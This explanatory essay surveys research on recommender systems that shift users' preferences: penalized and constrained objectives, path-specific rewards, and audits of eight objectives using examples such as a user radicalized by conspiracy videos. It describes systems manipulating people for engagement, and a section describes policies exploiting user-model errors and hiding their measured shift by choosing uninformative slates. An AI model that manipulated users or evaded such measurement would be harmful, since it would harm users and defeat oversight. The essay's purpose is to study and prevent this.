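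Counting the people a policy makes worse off is harder. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines the harm rate as the probability that a person's outcome is worse under one action than it would have been under another. In the paper's invented example, four patients receive either surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the best total outcome, 30, but a harm rate of one half. Using medication at the second step instead lowers the total only to 29 and halves the harm rate.

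Nobody lives under both policies, so the harm rate depends on an unobservable correlation ρ between a person's two possible outcomes. Suppose a new feed lowers the average interest in gambling by 1 point, and interest varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 under either feed. Li and colleagues' formula, which here assumes bell-shaped distributions, gives the share of people who end up more interested in gambling than they would have been under the old feed:

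| Correlation ρ | Share made more interested |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.98 | 16% |

Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ. Replaying each user under both policies in a simulator does not avoid the problem in practice, because the simulator has its own built-in correlation, which cannot be checked against any data.

A randomized experiment can still give a minimum for the share of people affected when ρ is unknown. If 3% of people on the new feed develop a very strong interest in gambling, compared with 2% on the old one, then, sampling error aside, the new feed caused that interest in at least 1% of people. The true figure could be as high as 3%, if the new feed also prevented the interest in the 2% who would have developed it on the old one.

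## Putting a penalty or a constraint into training

Once a designer can estimate how much a policy shifts people's preferences, she can subtract a penalty for that shift from the training reward, or set a limit that the shift may not exceed. With path-specific objectives, the system instead earns no reward from the changes it causes in people's preferences.

### The penalized objective

Carroll and colleagues start with engagement and subtract two distances. One is the distance from the user's initial preferences, and the other is the distance from her natural shift:

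objective = C − ν₁(C − I) − ν₂(C − N)

C, I and N value the same chosen items in different ways, each added up over all steps. C uses the preferences the user has when she makes each choice, I uses her initial preferences, and N uses the preferences she would have had under random slates. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the price of each distance. Collecting the terms gives

objective = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)C + ν₁I + ν₂N

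The penalized objective is a weighted sum of engagement as judged by three versions of the same user. In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues gave the three equal weight (ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3). They describe this as hedging their bets about how much to penalize a preference shift, while making explicit that the penalty isn't zero.

They write the final version as C + ν₁′I + ν₂′N and treat the new weights as settings to tune. This form comes from dividing the line above by 1 − ν₁ − ν₂, which works only while that number is positive. If ν₁ + ν₂ equals 1, the user's current enjoyment has no effect on a policy's score, and if the sum is greater than 1, more enjoyment lowers the score.

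An invented choice between two policies shows how the weights work when ν₁ and ν₂ both equal ν:

| | Current (C) | Initial (I) | Natural (N) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 2 | 4 | 10 − 14ν |
| Policy B | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 − 2ν |

Without a penalty, A beats B by 10 to 7. B wins once the penalty weight ν exceeds 0.25, and at 1/3 it leads by 6.3 to 5.3. Another policy, which scores 3, 6 and 6, is no better than B by any of the three valuations, and the user enjoys it much less. Yet at a weight of 0.6 it beats B by 6.6 to 5.8, because weights that high reward the system for giving people things they no longer like.

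### The training loop

Carroll and colleagues train the policy on simulated users, because experimenting on real people with half-trained policies would be slow and risky. Their Algorithm 3 generates one simulated user's history and the rewards that go with it:

1. Show her a first slate from the policy and draw her choice from the user model.
2. Estimate her initial preferences from the history so far.
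3. Estimate her current preferences from the same history.
4. Use Algorithm 2 to estimate what her preferences would be by now under the safe policy.
5. Let the policy pick the next slate, and draw her choice.
6. Value that choice by her current preferences and by her preferences under the safe policy. The difference is the penalty for this step.
7. Combine the penalty with engagement to get the reward, and return to step 2 until the run ends.

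After a batch of these runs, a standard reinforcement learning method adjusts the policy toward the slates that earned more reward, and the process repeats. This generally takes a lot of computation because step 4 runs one simulation inside another. The 2022 experiments were small enough to train each policy in under half an hour on a laptop.

The last line of the printed algorithm has a sign error. It adds the distance to engagement, while the stated objective subtracts it. If someone coded the line as printed, policy A would score 10 + 14ν and policy B would score 7 + 2ν, so A would score higher at every positive weight and training would encourage the shifts it was supposed to discourage. The error is probably only a misprint, because the experiments gave positive weight to the initial and natural valuations, which follows from subtracting the distances.

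### Limits on influence

Under a penalty, a policy can still cause a large shift if it earns enough engagement to pay for it. A hard limit rules this out. Kanwal and Tran propose one that they call bounded influence. At each step t, they take the distance Δ(t) between a person's expected preferences under the new policy and under the baseline. A policy is admissible only if

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ budget, and Δ(t) ≤ cap at every step

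The influence budget, B, is supposed to limit the total change, and the cap, δₘₐₓ, is supposed to limit its speed. As written, though, the cap limits how far a person is from the baseline, however quickly she got there. Suppose one feed moves a reader 10 points in the first week and keeps her there for ten weeks, while another moves her one point a week over the same period. Both stay within a cap of 10. A designer who wants to limit speed should cap the change in Δ from one week to the next. A limit of two points a week would allow the gradual feed but rule out the sudden one.

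The budget distinguishes the sudden feed, which uses 100 points, from the gradual one, which uses 55. But it counts a lasting change again every week, so a shift of only two points also uses 100 points if it lasts for 50 weeks. A reading tutor that gave a child a lasting love of books would eventually exhaust any budget, unless the tutor reversed the change.

Kanwal and Tran add further constraints, two of which concern regret and factual error:

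- Reflective endorsement limits how strongly the person, looking back at the end, would prefer a readily available alternative to what happened. She judges with preferences that the system may have changed, so this constraint needs an influence budget alongside it.
- Epistemic integrity requires that the expected error in any belief that shapes her preferences doesn't grow from one step to the next. It covers factual errors and leaves moral disagreements alone.

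For beliefs about the future, they suggest measuring error with the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. Suppose a reader gives a 60% chance to something that won't happen. Her error is 0.36. If a week of slates would raise her estimate to 70%, her error would rise to 0.49 and the policy would break the constraint. But the constraint doesn't account for how her beliefs would have changed without the policy. If a rumor at work was going to raise her estimate anyway, the policy would break the constraint without having caused the added error.

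Kanwal and Tran did not test any of these constraints, and they leave the budget size, distance measure and baseline to future work.

### A weight that adjusts itself

Most training methods need a single number to maximize, so engineers usually turn a limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training. The weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the system maximizes

engagement − λ × (shift − limit)

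After each update to the policy, the training code also updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (shift − limit))

Here η is a small step size. The weight rises while the shift is above the limit and falls, but never below zero, while the shift is under it. *LWGR* (2026) trains a recommender with this rule instead of a fixed weight tuned by hand. Its limit keeps the new model from becoming worse than a reference model, and doesn't concern users' preferences. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) uses such a weight to train a language model to be helpful within a limit on harm. The weight rose while the model exceeded the limit and fell once the model was within it.

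The same rule can choose between policies A and B, whose total distances from the two baselines are 14 and 2. Suppose the limit is 5 and η is 0.01. The weight starts at zero and training picks A, which raises the weight by 0.09 a round. In the fourth round the weight is 0.27, above the switching point of 0.25, so training picks B. The weight then falls by 0.03, to 0.24, and training picks A again. From then on, training picks A in one round out of four.

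The average shift over those four rounds is exactly 5, although A is far over the limit. A company could get the same average by giving A to a quarter of its users, who would each move 14 points. To protect individuals, a designer should apply the limit to the most affected users. She should also check that the final policy meets the limit, since meeting it on average during training doesn't guarantee this.

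When training can vary a policy smoothly, the weight often converges. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026) explains this weight, the multiplier, as a "shadow price", which is how much the objective would improve if the constraint were loosened by one unit. In the example, the final weight is 0.25, so loosening the limit by one point would raise the company's engagement by a quarter of a point.

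### When the estimated shift is wrong

Penalties and limits fail in different ways. This table shows which policy each would choose after various things go wrong:

| What goes wrong | Penalty, both weights at 1/3 | Strict limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B | B |
| The model detects only half of every shift | A | B |
| The model adds 4 to every shift | B | Neither |
| A earns 3 more from advertising | A | B |

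If the model detects only half of every shift, a penalty has half its intended strength. A limit of 5 would then allow true shifts of up to 10, but would still exclude A in this example. An error that adds the same amount to every policy's shift doesn't change how a penalty ranks the policies, because the ranking depends only on the differences between them. But it can make a limit impossible to meet, and a multiplier would then keep rising until engagement hardly counted.

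The advertising case is the best argument for a limit, because a fixed penalty that was strong enough last year may be too weak once a harmful policy becomes more profitable. A designer can also combine a limit that rules out the worst policies with a small penalty that discourages needless preference shifts among the rest.

### Taking away the reward for influence

Farquhar and colleagues designed path-specific objectives for what they call delicate state, meaning anything that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example. Training scores each action as if the delicate state had followed its natural course, so the designer doesn't have to decide which beliefs are good or how heavily to penalize a change.

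For a feed, this means counting the clicks that a slate would get from a user whose preferences had developed under the baseline. A music app would gain nothing by using three sessions to turn a listener into a fan, because training would score all later slates as if she weren't one.

This is close to the penalized objective with ν₁ + ν₂ = 1, but in Carroll and colleagues' version, the user still chooses items with her changed preferences, and the earlier preferences are used only to evaluate her choices. The system can therefore gain by keeping her preferences close to the initial ones, so that she keeps choosing items that rate highly under them. A path-specific objective uses baseline preferences to simulate her choices as well as to evaluate them, so the system gains nothing by changing her preferences or by keeping them fixed.

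Farquhar and colleagues first tested the idea in a small game in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is too slow and earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a man is standing on it, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in. The path-specific agent's training scores the short path as if the man were still standing there, so the agent takes the long path.

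When the agent was then made to act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the man into the river by accident. Once he was in the river, the agent took the short path. Similarly, a music service trained this way wouldn't try to turn listeners into fans of the band, but if a listener became a fan anyway, it would play her the band's music.

In their second test, on the toy news site, path-specific scoring slowed the drift in readers' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to training time. It left readers' loyalty to the site free to change, as the researchers intended, because they considered it acceptable to win loyalty through good service.

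They compared this with a remedy that Krueger and colleagues proposed, which moves recommenders between groups of users so that no recommender benefits from the shifts it causes. At first, moving the recommenders reduced drift because it slowed their learning. Later it made them more accurate, and the more accurate recommenders caused more drift.

Readers' interests still drifted under the path-specific objective, as a by-product of accurate recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad, and their method makes a system safe only when the delicate state is stable. In their example, the content a user finds most interesting also happens to be radicalizing, so a system that looks for interesting content will radicalize her without any incentive to do so. For such users, a designer still needs a penalty or a limit on the shift itself.

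The objective is also hard to estimate. Beyond a single step, even a perfect experiment can't identify how much of an action's effect passes through preferences, so designers have to rely on simulation or further assumptions.

### Recent work on objectives that limit drift

Engineers who study recommenders as control systems have recently worked on similar objectives. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), Mariano and Frasca reward recommendations that match a user's opinion and penalize polarization, forceful recommendations and deviation from the opinions people would reach without the system. For one person and one topic, with her baseline opinion set to zero, the reward at each moment is

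e·x·u − (d + p)x² − r·u²

Here x is her opinion and u is the position the system recommends. The weights are e for engagement, d for deviation from the baseline, p for polarization and r for forceful recommendations. Mariano and Frasca show that the problem is well behaved if

d + p > e² / 4r

With r at 1 and e at 2, the two penalties on her opinion must add up to more than 1. If the company doubles e to 4, the total must exceed 4. Doubling both x and u multiplies every term by four, so if engagement outweighs the penalties for mild opinions, it also does for extreme ones. In some of their examples that break the condition, opinions grow without limit, and others have no best policy. Real opinions don't grow forever, but the result is a reason not to raise the engagement weight without also raising the penalties.

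In *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), Mariano and Frasca add a penalty for recommending positions far from the user's current opinion, and they classify the ways such objectives fail. Their analysis assumes that the designer knows how opinions change and can observe them, which is a much stronger assumption than Carroll and colleagues made. In *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), Mariano and Frasca design policies that require data on the opinions of only part of the network.

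Other methods need less information or have narrower aims. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) uses only clicks to balance engagement against polarization, and its method reduced polarization in simulations. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) allows for changing interests but penalizes the consumption of harmful content, so a shift between two harmless tastes is not penalized. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a simpler approach, where the platform sometimes recommends content that differs from the user's opinion and tunes how often it does so. The paper calls this a crude way to manage the trade-off.

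A search of work up to early December 2026 found no recommender trained for real users under an explicit limit on preference shift.

### Choosing the weight or the budget

Nobody has published a tested method for choosing these numbers, but a company could start like this:

- Simulate the baseline policy twice and measure the distance between the runs. A limit below that distance would rule out every policy, including the baseline.
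- If the objective uses both initial preferences and natural shifts, measure how far apart those are. No policy can match both, so the limit has to leave room for the difference.
- Train policies with a range of weights, keeping ν₁ + ν₂ below 1. For each, compare engagement with the shift among the most affected 1% of users.
- Describe some of these shifts to users before launch and ask which they would accept. Set the limit below the size at which many people object.

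Kanwal and Tran argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. A feed that people watch for two hours a day therefore needs a stricter limit than a hardware store's search box, and better evidence that it stays within that limit.

### Exploiting errors in the user model

All these methods depend on a model of the user, and training searches for policies that score well under that model, whether or not the model is right. Suppose a company compares 1,000 policies that all have a true score of 10, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking policy will appear to score about 13. Reinforcement learning searches far more thoroughly and can find slates for which the model underestimates the shift.

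In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the learned user model overestimated the value of the unpenalized long-horizon policy trained on it. The sum of the policy's current, initial and natural valuations was 7.17 under the model but 3.36 with the true simulated users. Almost all of the gap came from the natural valuation. The model underestimated how far the policy moved users from their natural shift, at 5.0 points instead of 8.2.

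The model was probably inaccurate for slates unlike those in its data, since the unpenalized policy had no penalty to avoid and so no incentive to exploit the model's errors. The penalized policy did have that incentive, yet the model estimated its sum at 15.15, close to the true 15.52. That is encouraging, but the policies could choose between only six mixes of content. On a platform with millions of videos, a policy has many more chances to exploit an error.

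*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender on a more elaborate model of user engagement. Over ten simulated turns, the resulting policy earned more reward than one trained by direct imitation. But the same simulator trained and scored the policy, so this comparison can't show whether the policy exploited the simulator's errors. The paper describes the simulator as a useful stand-in for reward, "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior".

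A company can make exploitation harder by training several user models and penalizing the largest shift that any of them predicts. It can also keep the policy close to slates that earlier users have seen, and evaluate the policy with a model not used in training. These checks are weaker if all the models learned from the same logs, since they may share errors.

If training continues after launch, a policy can keep its estimated shift low by choosing slates that provide little evidence of change. For example, if a slate contains only sensational stories, every click will be on a sensational story, so it doesn't help the model detect a change in the reader's taste. The company can prevent this by reserving a few slates for a fixed, varied mix of stories that the policy doesn't control.

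## Checking what influence an objective still rewards

A penalty can leave some kinds of influence profitable, and a designer can often discover this on paper before training anything. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues introduced a model for doing so and used it to compare eight objectives. An audit based on their model has five steps:

1. List a few versions of the person that the system could bring about, including the present one.
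2. Write down how each action would move her from one version to another, and what would happen if the system did nothing.
3. Write down how much each version of her would value each action.
4. Find the policy that scores best under the objective, at several horizons.
5. Compare that policy with doing nothing. If every best policy alters the course of her preferences, the objective rewards influence.

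The last step also catches preference changes that are by-products. If the best policy changes her preferences, the objective fails the check even if the change itself earned no reward.

### A model with several reward functions

The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues' version, the Dynamic Reward Markov decision process or DR-MDP, has a whole set of reward functions:

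M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of world states, A is the set of actions the system can take, and Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ covers everything in her mind that affects her ratings, including her beliefs, emotions and preferences. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value she assigns, when in θ, to the system taking action a in state s and the world moving to s′. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world then moves to s′ and her cognitive state to θ′. Because T depends on a, the system can change which reward function she holds. Below, a "self" means the person in one cognitive state.

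A single reward function that treats her mind as part of the state must still assign one number to a step that changes her preferences. Suppose an action turns her from someone who rates it at −100 into someone who rates it at 100. Choosing −100 gives authority to her earlier self, and choosing 100 gives it to her later self. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent any such choice if its state includes the full history and it gives the whole reward at the end. Since this works equally well for every choice, it gives no reason to prefer one.

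### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his usual self. His two selves rate the actions like this:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Usual Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Real-time reward scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. The first conspiracy video earns −100 and each later one earns 100, so n steps of influence earn −100 + 100(n − 1), compared with 10n for leaving Bob alone. Influence earns less than inaction over two steps (0 versus 20) but more over three (100 versus 30). For three or more steps, the best policy is therefore to turn Bob into someone he would hate to be.

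One objection is that if Bob dreads this so much, his rating should be low enough to outweigh the later gains. Carroll and colleagues reply that conspiracist Bob could then raise his own ratings to match, and neither self would have a reason to stop escalating.

Real-time reward can even favor influence that no self wants. In another of their examples, a person's original self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the self that influence creates rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but real-time reward favors influence at every step except the last because the new self rates both options higher. An auditor should therefore check whether a supposed gain comes only from one self giving higher ratings overall.

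The numbers also don't determine which self to trust. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, but energized Diana does. Carroll and colleagues give her exactly the same ratings as Bob, yet many people would side with usual Bob and with energized Diana. No general rule that uses only the ratings and the transitions can do both.

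### Lock-in, and a reluctant poet

Judging everything by the person's initial preferences protects Bob if he starts in his usual state, because each conspiracy video then counts as −100 however he feels about it later. But if Bob is a conspiracist when the system learns his preferences, the result is reward lock-in, where the best policy keeps him a conspiracist and draws him back if he stops being one by chance. A system that relearned his preferences at each step would leave him alone after such a change, but until then it would still keep him a conspiracist.

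Carroll and colleagues also imagine an example of lock-in, set in a cooking game where doing a task makes the player like it more. The player starts out caring only about delivering plates. A robot helper that serves her initial preferences has an incentive to stop her from picking up an onion, even when picking it up would raise their score, because handling one onion would make her like the task. Under real-time reward, the robot has an incentive to make her like handling onions. Each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so she would have more to enjoy, and the robot could block the plates until her preferences change.

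Serving people's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Suppose he initially rates each step as a poet at 10 and each step without poetry at 0, but once he lives as a poet he dislikes it and rates it at −10 a step. Over ten steps, encouraging him throughout scores 100 by his initial preferences. By the preferences he holds at each step, it scores 10 for the first step and −90 for the other nine, or −80 in total. Leaving him alone scores 0 either way.

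Designers often score outcomes by people's initial preferences because the system then seems to get no reward for changing anyone. In Derek's case, the system gets no reward for the change itself, but it is still rewarded for giving him the life he initially preferred most, and that life changes him.

### Clickbait, and the trouble with short horizons

Clickbait shows that a short horizon can be unsafe, even though Bob's example makes it look safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader values a real news story at 10 and a clickbait story at 12. One clickbait story permanently disillusions her, and she then values news at 3 and clickbait at 1.

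A myopic policy shows her clickbait, because she gets 12 from it and only 10 from news. If it then switches to news, she gets 39 over ten steps instead of the 100 she would have had from news alone. A policy trained over exactly two steps shows news and then clickbait, for a total of 22, because nothing after the second step counts. If the system looks two steps ahead but makes a new plan at every step, it never reaches the end of a plan, so it always shows her news. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

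### What the horizon changes

Carroll and colleagues also prove that, under real-time reward, a long enough horizon makes some influence certain to pay. Their theorem assumes that:

- there are finitely many states and actions, and each action has a certain effect
- the person has two possible reward functions, and moves from θ₀ to θ′ only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach
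- she never moves back.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, in the long run, from following policy π when the world starts in s and the person in θ. Suppose some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where ε is positive, s′ is the state just after the change, and the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never causes the change. Then, once the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximizes real-time reward causes it.

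If the changed person can yield more reward per step than the unchanged one ever could, a patient system will change her. It gives up a fixed amount of reward to do so, and its gain grows with every step. The invented music fan meets the conditions if her fandom is permanent, since she clicks more often as a fan than before. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Bob doesn't meet them, because he recovers when the videos stop, but influencing him still increases the system's reward.

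Horizon length affects influence in three ways:

- Capability: a system can't learn a form of influence that takes 20 steps if its training looks only 10 steps ahead. A longer horizon brings more kinds of influence within reach.
- Payback: influence often costs reward at first, as it does with Bob, and a longer horizon leaves more time to recover the cost.
- Hidden costs: influence that does damage later, like clickbait, looks good until the horizon is long enough to include the damage.

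These effects can oppose each other. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, influence gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while inaction gives 1 per step. Influence is the best policy only at horizons from 6 to 15, so a designer who checked only horizons of 5 and 20 would miss it. Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait could likewise make fostering addiction worthwhile.

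Users' own reactions may add to the hidden harms. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* models people who care about keeping their original opinion. In the long run, they do better by clicking less and less until they stop, giving up enjoyment of the content in exchange for less drift. A long-horizon system could learn to avoid driving such people away, but a myopic one wouldn't account for that later loss.

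A system's horizon can also be hard to determine. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on watch time for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if such predictions are accurate enough and the platform keeps retraining them on data from its latest policy, the policy approaches the one that full reinforcement learning would find. An auditor should therefore judge the horizon by the longest-range metric in the system. The argument is weaker for real platforms, where predictions are poor, users' circumstances change, and a later stage often reorders the slate for variety.

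### Eight objectives and the 2022 penalty

In the table below, rₜ(θ) is the value that self θ gives to step t. The person's self is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θₙ at the end. Each formula is the quantity to maximize on average. The last row is the penalized objective that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022.

| Objective | Formula | Purpose | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ) | Let whoever lives through a moment rate it | Rewards turning people into selves who give higher ratings |
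| Final reward | Σ rₜ(θₙ) | Judge with hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections; favors influencing Bob even at a horizon of 1 |
| Initial reward | Σ rₜ(θ₀) | Remove the gain from changing preferences | Locks people in, or pushes them away, as with Derek |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) · rₜ(θ) | Avoid lock-in by following changes that would happen anyway | Gives up on improving on those changes; still pushes Derek |
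| Constrained real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ), if preferences evolve exactly as under inaction | Forbid influence, then please the person | Often leaves the system little or nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | rₜ(θₜ) for the current step only | Keep future gains out of training | Allows clickbait; makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ rₜ(θ∗) for one chosen self θ∗ | Rely on the self the designer thinks is right | Someone has to choose θ∗; can push people away from it |
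| ParetoUD | No worse than inaction for any self, and no other such policy is better for one self and as good for the rest | Allow only influence that every self accepts | Often permits only inaction |
| Penalized objective (2022) | Σ [(1 − ν₁ − ν₂)rₜ(θₜ) + ν₁rₜ(θ₀) + ν₂rₜ(self under random slates)] | Hedge between three valuations | Depends on the weights; keeps some lock-in |

Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy for each objective in each example. Where several policies tied, they reported the one that looked worst. Privileged reward is missing here because its result depends on which self is chosen. The clickbait results are for horizons below 3.

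| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influence | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step | Nudge |
| Final | Influence | Encourage until the last step | News | Nudge |
| Initial | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |
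| Myopic | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |

Bob's column necessarily matches Diana's in every row. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD protect Bob, Derek and the news reader, and both do so by choosing inaction every time, since showing news counts as inaction in the clickbait example.

To use the table on a real system, an auditor must find out whose judgment supplies the reward. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come closest to real-time reward, because each click comes from the user's present self. But if training pools ratings from many people in many moods, and the system can't distinguish between them, it optimizes for a fixed blend of their preferences. Carroll and colleagues class this as a privileged reward, even though nobody chose the blend and it may not match any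 real person's preferences.

### Why unanimity often means doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as self θ would rate it. ParetoUD picks a policy that meets this condition and that no other such policy improves on. The condition extends a suggestion by Pettigrew that a nudge is acceptable if the person approves of it both before and after. It also avoids comparing one self's numbers with another's, so a generous rater gains no advantage.

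The drawback is that every self can veto a policy. By usual Bob's preferences, a single conspiracy video lowers the total by 110, so no policy that ever shows him one can pass. Tired Diana also vetoes the trainer, even though an hour later she would be glad she had worked out.

The veto also extends to selves that only manipulation could create, because Θ includes every self the system can bring about. Taylor, who is undecided between cooking and teaching, can get help only because no possible self favors staying stuck. If the system could also turn Taylor into someone who valued being stuck, that self would block both careers. This standard therefore allows a system to help people less when it has more power to change their minds. That's a reasonable precaution with a system nobody trusts, but it would make most tutors and therapy chatbots useless. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if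 only inaction passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

### What the 2022 mixture fixes

The penalized objective does better than its separate parts on some of these examples, assuming equal weights, ten steps, and inaction as the natural course. Real-time reward alone favors influencing Bob by 800 to 100. His initial and natural selves each rate the videos at −1,000 in total, so under the penalized objective influence scores −400 and leaving him alone scores 100. For the news reader, initial or natural preferences alone favor constant clickbait over constant news by 120 to 100. The real-time reward for the same clickbait is only 21, because she values the first story at 12 and the other nine at 1 each. Clickbait therefore scores 87 under the penalized objective, below the 100 for news.

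Other faults remain:

- If Bob starts as a conspiracist, the mixture keeps him one, by 400 to −340. Natural-shifts reward alone would let him go, but his current and initial selves outvote it.
- Derek's initial and natural selves both want poetry, so encouraging him scores 40 and leaving him alone scores 0.
- If the designer trains a myopic policy on the mixture, it still shows clickbait, because all three valuations favor it at the first step.

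Changing the weights is only a partial fix. Over ten steps, ν₁ + ν₂ has to be above about 0.39 to protect usual Bob and below about 0.44 to protect Derek. If Derek's ambition were twice as strong, the upper limit would fall to about 0.26, and no single weight would protect both men. A platform with millions of users will have many of each kind.

### After the verdict that every objective has a fault

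Carroll and colleagues concluded that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They also concluded that there may be no definitive answer to what is best for someone whose preferences change. Designers can limit a system to actions that are unambiguously good, which often means it does nothing, or they can decide which influence is acceptable and risk being wrong. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without any theory of changing selves.

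The examples support a narrower claim than the conclusion. They prove that an objective can fail, but each has at most a few selves and ratings that the researchers chose, so they provide little evidence of how often it would. In the model, people also rate actions rather than changes of self, so a wish to become a different person enters only indirectly. An audit can miss any self that the auditor didn't think to list, which makes a failed audit much more informative than a passed one. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes the ability of AI agents to reshape human preferences as still poorly understood, so these lists will be incomplete for some time.

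Kanwal and Tran replied in 2026 that designers should express the difficult decisions as explicit constraints on a system that otherwise pursues people's well-being. They criticize ParetoUD for collapsing into inaction, which is slightly overstated. Inaction always meets the unanimity condition, but it loses to any policy that helps one self and harms none, as in Taylor's case. They are right that such cases are probably uncommon.

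Their constraints can treat Bob and Diana differently, which none of the eight formulas can do. Turning Bob into a conspiracist gives him false beliefs, which breaks their limit on factual error. A nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana. It may also bring what she does this evening closer to her longer-term commitments, and another of their constraints limits conflict between a person's actions and such commitments. The constraints use facts about beliefs and commitments that the ratings leave out.

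An influence budget is less helpful here. A budget of zero works much like constrained real-time reward, and an unlimited budget is the same as real-time reward. If the budget allows three conspiracy videos, showing them still earns 100, while leaving Bob alone earns 30. For changes of taste that involve no false belief, such as a new obsession with jazz, Kanwal and Tran's approach depends heavily on the budget and its baseline.

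In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) challenged the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. They proposed aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people affected. An AI tutor's standards could then allow it to interest a student in physics without settling whether the student's preferences before or after the change should count. The people negotiating those standards would still have to decide which kinds of influence suit the role.

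*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, makes that kind of decision in its rubric for spotting distorted values. A user who changes her position doesn't count as a case if she reflected on the chatbot's view, integrated it thoughtfully and feels it represents her own values. Regret about an action doesn't count either, unless she regrets values she took from the chatbot. The reflection requirement concerns how the change happened, and none of the eight objectives includes anything like it. The requirement that the new view feel like her own relies on her later self, as final reward does, so it has the same weakness.

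*Deflecting the Value Compass* (September 2026) suggests that this weakness matters in practice. In its experiment, three language models discussed dilemmas with people but withheld recommendations and left the decisions to them. People's value priorities still shifted in a common direction on average. Their ratings of the models were favorable and did not reflect the shift, so a system trained on such ratings would have received no signal of it.

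## What a penalty costs in engagement and accuracy

In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues trained four recommenders with direct access to the simulated users, so errors in the learned user model couldn't affect the results. The penalized recommenders gave equal weight to a user's current preferences, her initial preferences and those she would have had under random slates. The scores below are averages over 1,000 simulated histories:

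| Value of the chosen items, by | Myopic, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Long-horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 6.20 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | 3.61 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random slates | 2.01 | 3.10 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 9.69 | 12.90 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%, but it raised the score by initial preferences from roughly zero to 6.21 and more than doubled the sum.

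Engagement here means how much simulated users valued the items they picked, which fell by 30%. The number of clicks is the same under all four policies because every user picks one item at every step. A company therefore can't use the 30% figure to estimate how many people would use the app less or leave.

### Is 30% a slight loss?

Carroll and colleagues say the penalized policy comes at the "slight expense" of engagement, though few companies would call a 30% loss slight. But the unpenalized policy's engagement of 7.49 came from people whose preferences it had changed, and the same choices were worth nothing by their initial preferences. A designer who would never deploy that policy shouldn't count all of its engagement as lost to the penalty.

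Her realistic alternative is the myopic policy without a penalty, which scores 5.71. The penalized long-horizon policy scores 0.43 (about 8%) lower, so "slight" is a fair word for the loss in this comparison. Measured by initial preferences, the penalized policy scores three times as high as the myopic one.

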